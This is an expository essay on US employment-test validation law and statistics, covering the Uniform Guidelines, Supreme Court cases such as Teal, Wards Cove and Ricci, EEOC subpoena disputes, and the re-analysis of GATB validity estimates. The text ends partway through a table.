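A full study is expensive, and many employers do not have enough workers for one. A researcher needs about 85 people in the same or very similar jobs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3, and a fairness study needs enough people in each group. The agencies themselves called construct validation an "extensive and arduous effort". In 2026 the EEOC included the Guidelines in a set of rules it was reassessing because, according to Seyfarth, it considers such rules outdated, inconsistent with later law or unnecessarily burdensome.

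The Guidelines give employers several ways to reduce the cost of validation. An employer whose hiring procedure has no adverse impact does not have to do a validation study. If the procedure does have an adverse impact, the employer may change it to remove the impact, borrow a study under section 7, or share one with other employers under section 8. Employers can also use some criteria, such as error rates and absenteeism, without a full job analysis. These options help a small firm with a common job more than one with an unusual job, because no other employer has a study that the second firm can borrow.

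The complaint that the Guidelines rest on outdated science is harder to answer. The drafters relied on professional standards from 1974, which divided validity evidence into criterion, content and construct types. Psychologists later came to treat validity as a single judgment based on several sources of evidence, and many of them concluded that results from other workplaces carry over more readily than the drafters assumed in section 7. Defenders can point to section 5A, under which the agencies would evaluate new methods as the profession accepted them, and to an assurance in the questions and answers that the Guidelines were not meant to restrict new research. But the questions and answers also give the Guidelines precedence wherever they differ from other statements of professional principle. The agencies last added to the questions and answers in 1980, and they did not use section 5A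 to update the codified text, which still cites the 1974 standards.

The list of records has remained more useful than the theory of three types of validity. Someone who rejects that theory still needs to know who was in the sample, what the supervisors were rating and how the researchers chose the weights.

### The bottom line and *Connecticut v. Teal*

The agencies made one large exception to checking components. Under section 4C, if the total selection process has no adverse impact, they will usually not examine the individual steps or expect the employer to validate them. Lawyers call this the "bottom line" policy. An employer whose written test failed far more Black than white applicants could offset the disparity at the interview stage, and the agencies would normally not examine the test. They reserved the right to examine individual steps in some cases, such as when a test helps preserve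 job assignments from a period of open discrimination.

Connecticut tried to use this policy as a legal defense. In December 1978 the state gave a written test to 329 employees who wanted permanent posts as welfare eligibility supervisors. Those who failed could not be considered further. Winnie Teal and three other Black employees had each done the job provisionally for almost two years. They failed the test and sued in April 1979. More than a year later, about a month before the trial, the state promoted 46 people from among those who had passed. In choosing them, it considered their past work, their supervisors' recommendations and, to a lesser extent, seniority. It then applied what the court of appeals called an affirmative-action program, a description the state disputed.

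Counsel gave the Supreme Court the test results at oral argument, and the opinion on FindLaw includes the promotion numbers. A reader can use both to calculate the figures for each stage.

| Stage | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the test | 26 of 48 (54.2%) | 206 of 259 (79.5%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted, among those who passed | 11 of 26 (42.3%) | 35 of 206 (17.0%) | 2.49 |
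| Promoted, among all who took the test | 11 of 48 (22.9%) | 35 of 259 (13.5%) | 1.70 |

Multiplying the ratios for the two stages, 0.68 and 2.49, gives about 1.70 for the whole process. At the white pass rate, about 38 Black candidates would have passed the first stage instead of 26. The final totals don't show this shortfall of about 12 because the later stage favored Black candidates strongly enough to outweigh it.

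The two disparities also differ in statistical strength. By the OFCCP's method, the gap in pass rates is about 3.8 standard errors, well above the threshold of 2.0, while the gap in promotions is only about 1.7. The state was relying on a favorable promotion gap that could plausibly have been due to chance to offset a gap in pass rates too large for chance to plausibly explain.

In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Court rejected the defense by five votes to four. Brennan wrote that Title VII protects "any individual", and that a worker shut out by a test unrelated to the job has lost the opportunity to compete, whatever happens to other members of the group. The state could still win by showing that the test measured skills the job needed. Brennan also wrote that section 4C did not help Connecticut, because the agencies had described the policy as a use of their discretion that did not settle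 the legal question. The Justice Department filed a brief supporting Connecticut, which the EEOC declined to join.

Justice Lewis Powell's dissent accused the majority of mixing two kinds of case. He argued that because Teal and her colleagues had proved adverse impact with figures about a group, the state should be able to answer with figures about the same group. He also warned that employers might abandon tests, or that governments short of money might hire by quota. McConnell, in *Affirmative Action after Teal*, remarked on how often the Court's liberal members had stressed the right of the individual in this case.

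Powell's point about proof is serious if the question is whether an employer has harmed a group, but it does not help determine whether a particular test is any good. The final totals in Connecticut combine the effects of the test, the supervisors' recommendations and a late correction. An audit of a company's final hires would similarly miss bias in a résumé scorer if recruiters had compensated for it, even though the people the scorer rejected would still not have reached a recruiter.

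### Naming the responsible component

*Teal* concerned a test that people had to pass, but many employers leave the decision to a manager's judgment. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), Clara Watson, a Black bank teller, had applied for four promotions, and each time a white candidate got the job. The bank had no precise criteria and relied on its supervisors' discretion. The Supreme Court held that adverse-impact law covers subjective decisions too. Otherwise, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor reasoned, an employer could escape *Griggs* by adding an interview to a test and not treating the score as decisive, while still giving the score nearly as much weight. The same reasoning would cover a recruiter who sees an algorithm's score and is formally free to ignore it.

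The justices did not agree on what a challenger must prove. Writing for only four of them, O'Connor said that a challenger has to isolate the specific practice responsible for a disparity, and that employers need not always produce a formal validation study.

A majority adopted the requirement a year later, by five votes to four, in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989). At salmon canneries in Alaska, Filipino and Alaska Native workers held most of the unskilled jobs on the cannery lines, and white workers held most of the better-paid jobs elsewhere. The workers blamed several practices, including nepotism, a preference for rehiring and separate hiring channels. The Court held that they had to show what each practice contributed to the disparity. It also reduced the employer's burden to producing evidence of a business justification, and the challenger had to persuade the court that the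 justification was inadequate.

Justice Byron White answered the objection that workers could not trace a disparity to one practice from outside the company. He wrote that they could obtain the employer's files through discovery, the pretrial exchange of evidence, and that the Uniform Guidelines required employers to keep records of each component's impact. Stevens replied in dissent that the canneries had not preserved such records. White acknowledged in a footnote that an exemption for seasonal jobs might have limited the canneries' duty to keep them. The Court thus made proof depend on component records that the workers in this case did not have.

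In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress reversed much of the decision and returned the burden of justifying a challenged practice to the employer. Fischer notes that Congress drew significantly on the Guidelines when it wrote the Act, although it enacted only the theory of disparate impact, not the Guidelines themselves. Congress compromised on whether a challenger must name the components responsible. A challenger must show that "each particular challenged employment practice" causes a disparate impact. But if the challenger demonstrates that the elements of the decision-making process are "not capable of separation for analysis", the court may treat the whole process as one practice.

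### One score from hundreds of features

The Act does not define that phrase, but Congress directed courts to a short interpretive memorandum, which cites *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977) as an example. Alabama required prison guards to be at least 5 feet 2 inches tall and weigh at least 120 pounds, and defended both rules as measures of strength. The memorandum lets a court analyze such "functionally-integrated practices" as one practice when they are components of the same test or standard.

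Figures from *Dothard* show why it can be difficult to separate the effects of even two simple rules. Nationally, the height rule alone would have excluded 33.3% of women, and the weight rule alone 22.3%. Together they would have excluded 41.1% rather than the sum of 55.6%, because about 14.5% of women fell below both minimums. Dropping the weight rule would therefore have reduced the share of women excluded by only 7.8 percentage points, not 22.3. The exclusion of women who failed both rules can't be attributed to one rule over the other, since either would have been enough to exclude them.

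A résumé scorer with 300 features may contain many such overlaps. Suppose it uses both the length of gaps between jobs and total years of experience, and mothers who took time off have longer gaps and fewer years of experience. Removing one feature might leave the impact ratio almost unchanged, because the other carries much of the same information. If the score is a simple weighted sum, an analyst can still calculate how many points each feature adds to an applicant's score. In a more complex model, the effect of a career gap may depend on the applicant's occupation, the age of their degree and dozens of other values, so there is no fixed way to divide the points among the features.

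An employer could point out that software is easier to take apart than a manager's intuition, because an engineer can delete a feature, retrain the model and score every applicant again. These tests provide useful evidence about alternatives, but their results depend on which features the engineer removes together. The memorandum's example also suggests that a court may treat the inputs to one score as one practice even when somebody could test them separately. The argument for doing so is strongest when the model combines all its features into a single number and the employer acts only on that number.

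If a court accepts that a model's elements cannot be separated, the challenger can start with just a record of who applied, each person's group, and the score or decision each received. The employer must then justify the score as a whole. But the challenger has to prove that the elements are inseparable, and a model may be separable even if outsiders cannot see how it works. A challenger with only black-box access may be unable to tell a thoroughly blended model from a few independent rules. They would need at least a list of the model's features and an explanation of how it combines them.

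The exception also does not apply to a whole hiring process just because a company buys it as one package. If an employer uses a résumé scorer, then a video interview, then a background check, and keeps counts after each step, a court can examine the steps separately, as in *Teal*. Section 16Q of the Guidelines treats a "combination of measures," such as the scorer, as a selection procedure, so an employer following section 15B would have to both document the scorer as a whole and report the weights inside it.

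## 1979 to 2017: disputes over who may see a test and its data

The Uniform Guidelines contain no rule about showing a test to a union, and they require the employer, not the company that sold it the test, to produce evidence. Courts had to settle those matters and decide how much access an agency investigating one person's complaint could have to records about everyone else.

### Detroit Edison and the offer of a psychologist

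In 1971 Detroit Edison, an electric utility, had six openings for instrument technicians at its power plant in Monroe, Michigan. Ten workers from the plant applied, but all of them scored below the 10.3 points the company required on a set of aptitude tests, and it hired people from outside their bargaining unit instead. The union's contract called for promotion by seniority where candidates' abilities did not differ significantly, so the union filed a grievance and asked for the testing records.

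The company handed over its validation studies and a consultant's report on its testing program. It later added the raw scores without names, an explanation of the scoring and 146 sample questions. It refused to release the real questions, the workers' answer sheets or the scores with names attached. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the company had promised test-takers confidentiality and feared that the questions would reach future applicants. An appeals judge noted in a dissent, printed in Cetient's *National Labor Relations Board v. The Detroit Edison Company*, that even the company's managers could not see the test papers.

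The union accepted that the tests predicted performance on average. The transcript of the U.S. Supreme Court argument, *Detroit Edison Company v. National Labor Relations Board* (1978), shows that it wanted the questions to help find people who scored below the cutoff but could do the job. The company's lawyer said that 80% of people below the cutoff would fail at the job, which means that about one in five would succeed. Some of the sample questions tested words such as "homage" and "droll". If an experienced worker had answered the science questions well and lost his points on vocabulary, the union could argue that his score was a poor guide to whether he could calibrate a gauge. A validation study cannot support that argument, because it measures how scores and performance correlate across a group.

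The union's position was compatible with its concession that the tests were valid, though one justice called the two inconsistent. A test that is right about four in five low scorers is useful to the employer but still misjudges one in five.

An arbitrator heard the grievance without seeing the questions. He found the tests valid but the cutoff too high, and told the company to reconsider three workers who had scored between 9.3 and 10.3. It promoted one. The validation statistics and unnamed scores were enough to expose a problem with the cutoff. But if any of the other seven workers had failed because of irrelevant questions, this evidence could not help them.

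Meanwhile the union complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the duty to bargain. At the hearing, the company offered to give the tests and answer sheets to an industrial psychologist of the union's choice. The union declined because it did not want to hire an outsider for ordinary grievance work. The Board ordered the company to deliver everything directly to the union. The union could not copy the tests or show them to likely test-takers, and it had to return them after the arbitration.

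In March 1979 the Supreme Court set that order aside. It found, by five votes to four, that the Board's conditions did not protect the questions and answer sheets. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that such restrictions are only as effective as the penalties behind them. The union had not been a party when the appeals court enforced the order, so a judge might have been unable to punish it for a leak. The Court also held, by six votes to three, that the company could insist on each worker's consent before releasing named scores, partly because it had evidence that earlier disclosures had led to harassment and that some low scorers had quit as a result. The Sixth Circuit then refused, in *National Labor Relations Board v. Detroit Edison Company*, to enforce direct delivery of the tests or unconditional release of the scores.

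Justice Byron White thought the majority had overestimated the danger of a leak, because the union would have to deal with the company for years and represented workers who had passed the test fairly and would resent one. He worried that the cost of a psychologist might stop a union from asking at all. The Board's lawyer had said that an engineer who knew power plants might be more useful than a psychologist, because the union's question was about the job, not statistics. White also objected to the consent rule, since a few refusals could hide a pattern of bias. In any case, everyone at the plant already knew that all ten applicants had scored below 10.3.

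Stewart had the better argument about enforcement, because a company cannot take back a leaked test, and Detroit Edison's lawyer said that validating a new one would take years. White's argument was stronger on cost, because someone has to pay the expert intermediary who protects the test, and here it would have been the union.

A federal appeals court was still relying on the privacy part of the ruling in 2011, in a dispute over Postal Service test scores. Courthouse News Service reported that the court accepted privacy as a possible limit on disclosure, even though the Postal Service had warned applicants that their scores might go to unions.

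### Kronos and the vendor's studies

Detroit Edison's lawyer conceded to the justices that labor law had obliged the company to hand over its validation studies. Thirty years later, a test vendor went to court to avoid giving such studies to the EEOC. (Access to a vendor's records is also an issue in discovery in *Mobley v. Workday*, a later lawsuit against a maker of hiring software.)

Vicky Sandy, who has hearing and speech impairments, applied in May 2007 to work as a cashier, bagger and stocker at a Kroger supermarket in West Virginia. She took a personality test made by Kronos, in which applicants rate their agreement with 50 statements such as "You are always cheerful". She scored 40%. In its summary for the store, Kronos described her as less likely to "listen carefully, understand and remember" and suggested that the interviewer listen for clear enunciation. Kroger turned her down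 and admitted relying partly on the test. Sandy complained to the EEOC under the Americans with Disabilities Act. That law requires employers to justify tests that screen out disabled people, in much the same terms as Title VII.

In January 2008 the EEOC asked Kroger for any validity studies. Kroger sent none, and the EEOC was unsure whether it even had access to them. (The Guidelines tell buyers to settle this before they buy, but they do not cover disability.) In March the EEOC sent a subpoena to Kronos. A later version demanded:

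- validation studies, user manuals and job analyses
- correspondence about Kroger and the scores of individual test-takers
- anything on adverse impact by disability or race

The EEOC had added race to its investigation after finding an article, co-written by a Kronos employee, indicating that minority applicants at a large retailer did worse on the test.

Kronos objected that the material was irrelevant to Sandy's complaint and contained trade secrets. The trial judge called the subpoena's scope "breathtaking" and narrowed it. The appeals court reviewed his limits in *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Kronos Incorporated* (Chagares, 2010). After he added new limits, the court reviewed the case again in a second opinion with the same title (Chagares, 2012).

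| Trial judge's limit | Appeals court's decision |
|---|---|
| West Virginia only | Removed in 2010, because Kroger used the test nationwide |
| January 2006 to May 2007 only | Removed in 2010, because earlier and later results allow comparison |
| Cashiers, baggers and stockers only | Removed in 2010, because Kroger reportedly used the test for every retail job |
| Only studies done for Kroger | Removed in 2010 |
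| Other customers' studies only if Kronos "relied upon" them for Kroger's test | Removed in 2012 |
| Only validation studies that concern disability | Removed in 2012 |
| No request for documents on race | Kept in 2010 |

The court applied a standard from an earlier Supreme Court case, under which the EEOC may obtain material that "might cast light on" the complaint. A study from another retailer can cast light on a complaint if it shows that the test predicts performance poorly. The "relied upon" limit would have been especially bad because a vendor is unlikely to build a product on unfavorable studies, which are the ones an investigator most needs to see.

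Kronos also argued that nobody had to validate a test for its effect on disabled people. Judge Chagares agreed but thought the argument was irrelevant. The EEOC wanted existing studies, and Kronos's lawyer conceded that a general validation study is relevant to whether the test predicts job performance.

The judges kept the limit on race because Sandy is white and had complained only about disability. They called the EEOC's request a "fishing expedition". The EEOC could not request documents to look for effects by race, but the court explained in 2012 that if documents produced for other reasons revealed such an effect, it could open a separate case on its own initiative.

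Kronos could not withhold anything as a trade secret, but its trade secrets did justify a confidentiality order. The trial judge's first version required the EEOC to return the documents within ten business days of closing its investigation and to destroy its own notes soon after giving notice of a right to sue. The appeals court rejected that order in 2010 because the judge had given no reasons for it, and warned him that federal law restricts the destruction of government records. In 2012 it agreed that some order was reasonable, since a leak could make the test worthless to Kronos's customers and help its competitors. But it struck out two terms, one that confined the EEOC to using the material in Sandy's case and one that let Kronos block release under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. It allowed the trial judge to rewrite the second term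 to cover only material that really was commercially sensitive.

The EEOC accepted other restrictions. It would not show the documents to Sandy or her agents during the investigation, and it would follow a set procedure before giving them to outside experts. It was also willing to let Kronos black out the names of other customers and any information solely about race.

The remaining question was who would pay for answering the subpoena. Kronos had estimated that the original version covered more than 11 million documents and would cost between $656,184 and $1,161,119 to answer. Its estimate for the narrowed version was $75,000, apparently without supporting evidence, and the trial judge split that cost evenly between Kronos and the EEOC. The appeals court told him to reconsider the split by asking whether the cost exceeded what Kronos could reasonably expect to bear as a cost of doing business,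 and to consider that Kronos was not the company under investigation.

### McLane and the names of test-takers

Damiana Ochoa worked for an Arizona subsidiary of McLane, a grocery distributor that required a strength test of employees returning from medical leave. She failed it three times after maternity leave, and the company fired her. She complained to the EEOC in January 2008. According to Business Insurance, the agency eventually widened its investigation to all McLane facilities nationwide.

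McLane supplied each Arizona test-taker's sex, type of job, reason for taking the test and result. It withheld social security numbers, addresses and telephone numbers, and replaced names with ID numbers that, according to Hall Approved, it had created solely to answer the EEOC. McLane also refused to disclose when and why it had later dismissed some of the test-takers.

The trial judge thought the anonymous records were enough for the time being, because the EEOC could use them to work out whether women failed more often. The records were enough to calculate an impact ratio, but they could not show whether managers had excused men who failed and fired women who failed, which would be disparate treatment. Watford (2017), in *EEOC v. McLane Co*, used nearly the same example to explain why the EEOC wanted to telephone people.

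Watford's court had first ruled for the EEOC in 2015, after reviewing the trial judge's decision afresh. In April 2017 the Supreme Court told it to review for "abuse of discretion" instead, which means leaving a trial judge's decision on a subpoena alone unless the judge made a legal error or a serious misjudgment. Willamette Law Online's *McLane Co. v. EEOC* (2017) lists seven justices behind the opinion, with Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissenting in part. Both sides had already agreed on that standard, so the Court had to appoint a lawyer to argue for fresh review, according to LexBlog. Garden, in *Court unanimously adopts abuse-of-discretion review*, called the decision a narrow loss for the EEOC and predicted that the agency would win in the end.

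It did so seven weeks later. Watford wrote that the trial judge had asked whether the EEOC needed the names, when the statute requires only that they be relevant. An appeals court can overturn a ruling based on the wrong legal test even under the deferential standard. The EEOC did not have to take McLane's word that it applied the strength test neutrally, or prove a disparity before asking for names.

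The EEOC could get named scores without the workers' consent that the union in Detroit needed, mainly because the two relied on different laws. Under labor law, the employer's duty to share information depends on the circumstances, so a court can weigh privacy against the union's need. Title VII gives the EEOC a right to relevant evidence and makes it unlawful for its staff to publicize what they obtain before a formal proceeding begins. Investigators therefore faced the kind of penalty that Stewart had found missing in the union's case.

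### Kaplan and race guessed from photographs

McLane knew which of its test-takers were women, but Kaplan, which runs colleges, had no record of race for the applicants whose credit histories it checked. In February 2009 Kaplan hired Shandria Nichols, who is Black, as a financial aid adviser, and fired her ten days later because of her credit report. The EEOC sued, alleging that the credit checks had an adverse impact on Black applicants.

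Neither Kaplan nor its background-check company had records of applicants' race, according to the EEOC's *Opening Brief of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as Appellant* (2013). The brief argues that section 4A of the Guidelines required Kaplan to keep that information. To determine applicants' race, the EEOC sent lists of applicants to state motor vehicle departments. Eleven states supplied records of race, and 36 states and the District of Columbia supplied driver's license photographs.

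Kevin Murphy, an industrial psychologist working for the EEOC, asked five people to sort about 900 photographs into "African-American", "Asian", "Hispanic", "White" or "Other". They could also see each person's name. He accepted a classification if at least four of them agreed, and for 11.7% of the photographs they did not. In the end, Murphy had race data for 1,090 of 4,670 applicants, and he found that the credit check flagged a higher share of Black applicants than white ones.

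The trial judge excluded Murphy's evidence, and the EEOC had no other proof of adverse impact. In *EEOC v. Kaplan Higher Education Corp* (2014), a three-judge Sixth Circuit panel upheld the exclusion and dismissed his procedure as a "homemade methodology". Murphy could compare the raters' answers with other records for only 57 people. The answers matched motor vehicle records for 45 of 47 people and Kaplan's personnel data for eight of ten. Murphy conceded that 57 was too few to establish the method's reliability. The panel also noted that the EEOC itself discouraged employers from identifying race by sight unless an employee refused to state it.

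The sample was the more serious problem. Of the 1,090 applicants whose race Murphy had identified, 23.8% had failed the credit check, against 13.3% of all 4,670, so only about 10% of the remaining 3,580 had failed. Murphy answered that the gap between Black and white applicants cannot be inferred from an overall failure rate alone. That is true, but a sample with too many failures can distort an impact ratio. Suppose that 20% of all Black applicants and 10% of all white applicants fail. The pass rates are 80% and 90%, for a ratio of 0.89. If both groups' failure rates are twice as high in the sample, the pass rates become 60% and 80%, and the ratio falls to 0.75, which is below the four-fifths threshold only because of who was in the sample.

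The EEOC answered the objection about photographs with results that left out everyone whose race Murphy had identified only from a photograph. Among the remaining applicants, 34.2% of Black and 54.1% of white applicants passed the first stage of the credit check, a ratio of 0.63. The sample was still open to doubt because these results excluded even more of the applicants. The disparity may well have been real, but without a record of race from the time people applied, the EEOC could not prove it to the court's satisfaction.

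The appeals judges did not discuss whether Kaplan should have kept such records. Under section 4D, an employer that lacks impact data risks an inference against it, but here the agency lost because the data were missing. Murphy also could not at first open Kaplan's personnel database, which was in a proprietary format, and he added it to his analysis only after receiving a usable version.

### Ricci and the report nobody requested

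New Haven, Connecticut, could get evidence about its fire department's promotion exams under its contract with IOS, the consulting firm that prepared them. The contract provided for a technical report after the exams, in which IOS would describe its methods and analyze the results. Among candidates for captain, 16 of 25 white firefighters passed (64%), as did three of eight Black and three of eight Hispanic firefighters (37.5% each), giving an impact ratio of 0.59. City officials did not request the report in January 2004, according to the opinion on Midpage. With both supporters and opponents of the exams threatening to sue, the city threw the results out.

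Frank Ricci and other firefighters then sued for intentional discrimination and won. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for five justices of the Supreme Court that an employer in this position needs a "strong basis in evidence" that keeping the results would make it liable for adverse impact. The pass rates alone did not provide one, because they bear only on the first step of an adverse-impact case. Even for that step, the captain results are weak evidence, since the gap between white and Black candidates is about 1.3 standard errors by the OFCCP's method, below the usual threshold of 2.0. The technical report would have addressed the second step, whether the exam was related to the job.

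A report that IOS wrote about its own exam would have needed checking, but it might have given the city weaknesses to cite or given officials a reason to keep the results. New Haven acted on a disparity without the document most likely to show whether the exam was any good. Ford, by contrast, had done its own study of an alternative test, and that study had helped its opponents.

### Safeguards, delay and the employers' case

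In the disputes over access, the owners of the records usually ended up negotiating conditions rather than withholding everything. Courts trusted conditions backed by a penalty or professional duty. A psychologist who leaks a test risks their professional standing, and an EEOC investigator who leaks one breaks the law, but the union in Detroit had made no enforceable promise. Courts were more suspicious of conditions that gave the owner control over the investigation, such as letting Kronos block public release or letting McLane decide that the EEOC could manage without names.

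These disputes took years. The Supreme Court ruled on Detroit Edison's tests about eight years after the workers failed them. The EEOC was still in court over the Kronos documents four and a half years after its first subpoena, and over McLane's list of names more than nine years after Ochoa complained. By then, telephone numbers from 2008 would have been of limited use. A paper test might have stayed the same during such a dispute, but a vendor that updates a résumé scorer every few months would have replaced it many times.

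Employers could reply that broad requests caused some of the delay. Sandy applied to one store and Ochoa worked for one subsidiary, yet both complaints led to nationwide investigations. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *McLane Company, Inc. v. EEOC* reproduces McLane's questions to the Supreme Court. In the second, McLane argued that the appeals court had defined relevance so broadly that it had effectively abolished the legal limits on the EEOC's powers. The people whose details McLane withheld had not complained to anyone, and some might not have wanted a federal investigator to contact them. Dorsey & Whitney's *McLane Co. v. EEOC* (2017) advised employers to review subpoenas carefully and raise their objections before the trial judge, whose decision would now be harder to overturn.

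The employers' argument about relevance is weak. If a chain gives the same test everywhere, results from one state are a small and possibly unusual sample of how it works. The same was true of Murphy's sample of 1,090 Kaplan applicants. The employers' argument about cost is better, particularly for a vendor that nobody has accused of anything. A company may object that a subpoena is unduly burdensome even if it seeks relevant information. But the appeals court in *Kronos* sent the question of how to divide costs back to the trial judge, and Watford did the same with McLane's objection about burden, so neither ruling settled how much a company must spend to let an investigator check its test.

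## 1989 to 2022: what re-analysis of validity data changed

Much of the litigation over access was based on the assumption that an outside expert might read a validation study and reach a different conclusion from its author. That happened with the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), a set of 12 tests covering nine abilities, from verbal skill to finger dexterity. The U.S. Employment Service, the federal job-placement agency, ran more than 700 validity studies of the battery from the 1940s onward. In 1983 the psychologist John Hunter estimated from these studies that scores correlate at about 0.5 with job performance. Researchers who later re-examined the data and his assumptions put the figure closer to 0.3.

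### Pooling studies from many workplaces

Under the Uniform Guidelines, an employer has to validate a test for its own jobs or borrow a study from a closely similar workplace. In the late 1970s, Hunter and Frank Schmidt began to argue that this requirement was usually unnecessary. A test might seem to work in one plant and fail in the next, as Joseph Tiffin's tests did from one job group to another at the Albemarle mill. Hunter and Schmidt attributed most of that variation to small samples. Their method, validity generalization, pools many studies, estimates how much the results would vary by chance, and treats only the remaining variation as real differences between jobs.

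The GATB data fit this argument well. The National Research Council's *GATB Validities*, a chapter in a 1989 review of the battery, tabulates 755 studies. Correlations between the cognitive score and job or training performance ranged from below −0.2 to above 0.7, and about half fell between 0.11 and 0.30. Among the 33 studies with more than 300 workers, 85% had correlations in that narrower range.

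Pooling makes the average more stable but doesn't raise it. Schmidt and Hunter argued that the raw average understates how well a test works, for two reasons.

Two supervisors who rate the same worker's performance often disagree, and the random error in their ratings makes the correlation between test scores and performance look weaker than it is. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability, which would be 1 if the ratings contained no random error. Researchers often estimate reliability by correlating two supervisors' ratings of the same people.

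The other reason is range restriction. Only people who were hired have performance records. If an employer hired only high scorers, their scores will be close together, and small differences in score will say little about who works better. The test may have done its most useful work by screening out applicants who never got a performance rating. The standard correction is:

corrected correlation = (r × U) ÷ √(1 + r² × (U² − 1))

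- r is the correlation among hired workers, after any correction for unreliable ratings.
- U is S ÷ s.
- S is the standard deviation of test scores among all applicants, a measure of how widely the scores spread around their average.
- s is the standard deviation among the people hired.

This version of the formula assumes that the employer selected people on the test itself. If the hired workers' scores are as spread out as the applicants', U is 1 and the formula leaves the correlation unchanged.

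### One correlation, two answers

Take an observed correlation of 0.25. Hunter assumed that ratings have a reliability of 0.60, and later accounts give his average ratio of hired to applicant spread as 0.67. The calculation has two steps:

1. Correct for the ratings: 0.25 ÷ √0.60 = 0.32.
2. Correct for range, with U = 1 ÷ 0.67 = 1.49: (0.32 × 1.49) ÷ √(1 + 0.32² × (1.49² − 1)) = 0.45.

A more cautious analyst might assume a reliability of 0.80, make no range correction, and get 0.25 ÷ √0.80 = 0.28. Squaring each result gives the share of the variation in performance that the scores account for, which is about 20% at 0.45 and about 8% at 0.28. Most of the gap between 0.28 and 0.45 comes from the range correction, since lowering the reliability from 0.80 to 0.60 only raises the result from 0.28 to 0.32.

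An analyst could estimate both inputs from ordinary personnel records. Estimating reliability requires separate ratings of the same workers by at least two supervisors. Estimating range restriction requires the test scores of everyone who applied, including those rejected, and an account of how the employer chose among them. The individual records that the Guidelines call for would supply the ratings but not the rejected applicants' scores, because they cover only the workers in the study.

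### The National Academy's review

The Employment Service wanted to use the GATB for every kind of job, including thousands that nobody had studied, and justified this with Hunter's analysis. A National Academy of Sciences committee examined the plan in *Fairness in Employment Testing* (National Research Council, 1989), edited by John Hartigan and Alexandra Wigdor.

Hunter had used 515 studies covering 38,620 workers. The committee also received 264 newer studies covering almost as many people. In the older studies, the average observed correlation was 0.25 for each of the battery's three combined scores. In the newer ones, it was 0.21 for the cognitive score, 0.17 for the perceptual score and 0.13 for the score based on coordination and dexterity. These correlations are uncorrected, so disagreements about how to correct them cannot explain the decline.

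The committee accepted that validity evidence from some jobs can carry over to others, but it rejected Hunter's range correction. Hunter had no applicant scores, so he pooled the workers from all his studies and used the spread of their scores as the applicant spread for every job, as if the entire national workforce had applied for each one. The committee objected that highly educated people tend not to apply for minimum-wage jobs. When it pooled workers within each of five broad job families instead, the spread was 6% to 14% narrower than across all jobs. The committee agreed that range restriction must have some effect, but it made no correction because it had no applicant data.

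The committee also had little evidence about the reliability of supervisors' ratings. Only 285 of the 755 studies reported a reliability figure, and most of those figures came from asking the same supervisor twice, about two weeks apart. Supervisors may remember their first answers, which makes the ratings look more consistent than they are. The committee counted four studies that compared different supervisors. Its reliability figure of 0.80 was therefore an assumption, as Hunter's 0.60 had been, but it produced a smaller correction.

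The committee's final estimate of validity was about 0.30 across all the studies, with the true validity between 0.20 and 0.40 for about 90% of the jobs studied. The Employment Service's technical reports had tended to give estimates of 0.5 or more.

Some of the committee's figures are hard to reproduce. It gave 0.35 as the corrected value for the older studies, but dividing their average of 0.25 by √0.80 gives only 0.28. The committee may have started from a combination of the three scores that predicts better than any one of them. It also put Hunter's spread ratio at 0.80, while later papers report 0.67. The worked example comes to 0.39 with a ratio of 0.80 but 0.45 with 0.67, which is much closer to the overall figure of 0.47 that the committee attributed to Hunter for the cognitive score.

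### A decline nobody could explain

Because the committee had access to the data, it could test several explanations for the weaker results in the newer studies. Neither the mix of jobs nor the kind of performance measure accounted for the drop. Range restriction couldn't explain it either, because the newer workers' scores were slightly more spread out. The newer studies included more Black workers, for whom the tests predicted performance less well, but the difference was too small to explain much.

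Another proposed explanation was that researchers had combined workers from several employers, each with its own standard of good performance. For 174 studies, the committee had individual workers' records with employer codes, so it could calculate the correlations separately for each employer with at least ten workers. This check would have been impossible with only a table of published coefficients. The results were essentially the same as before.

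The National Research Council called the decline a mystery. Hunter's studies had written reports, and when the committee compared 50 randomly chosen reports with the computer file, the numbers agreed very well. The newer studies had no written reports, and the file of scores would not show whether researchers had changed how they recruited workers or collected ratings.

### The 2022 revision

Hunter's estimate stayed in use despite the committee's criticism. In 1998 he and Schmidt published a widely cited summary of 19 hiring methods. It gave a validity of 0.51 for cognitive tests, based on Hunter's analysis of GATB studies in jobs of medium complexity, and the same value for structured interviews, in which every applicant answers standardized questions. The summary listed only corrected values. The uncorrected values, which the Guidelines call for, were 0.28 for both methods.

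Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, argued that the field had overcorrected for range restriction for decades. They acknowledged that they had used the same methods in their research and taught them to students.

Their argument depends on how researchers collect the data. In some studies the employer gives a test to applicants and uses it to decide whom to hire, which can narrow the range of scores a great deal. But most validation research is concurrent, like Tiffin's study of current workers, and the employer usually chose those workers in some other way, perhaps by interview. The hired workers' test scores are then restricted only to the extent that interview results and test scores go together. If the applicants' spread is set at 1 on both measures, the formulas in the paper reduce to:

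spread of hired workers' test scores = √(1 − c² × (1 − k²))

Here c is the correlation between interview and test scores among applicants, and k is the spread of interview scores among those hired. Suppose c is 0.50 and an employer hires the top half of applicants by interview, which makes k about 0.60. The spread of test scores among those hired is then √(1 − 0.25 × 0.64), or 0.92, so the right correction is about 9%. If the employer had hired the top half on the test itself, that spread would be 0.60 and U would be 1.67.

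Employers in the GATB studies did not use the scores to hire, so the studies could have only indirect range restriction, which occurs when test scores correlate with whatever the employer did use. For an employer that hires the top half, Hunter's ratio of 0.67 would require that correlation to be about 0.93. According to Sackett and colleagues, correlations between different hiring methods rarely exceed 0.50.

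Other analysts had calculated a correction from the few studies with applicant data and applied it to the rest. In a European review of cognitive tests, only 20 of 120 studies supplied a figure for U, and some of those figures were inferred from hiring rates. Correcting for the average U of 1.61 and for unreliable ratings raised the observed correlation from 0.29 to 0.62, although 78% of the studies had tested current employees.

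The table separates the effect of dropping the range correction from the effect of bringing in other studies.

| | Observed, in the studies behind the 1998 figure | 1998 estimate | Same studies, corrected only for ratings | 2022 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
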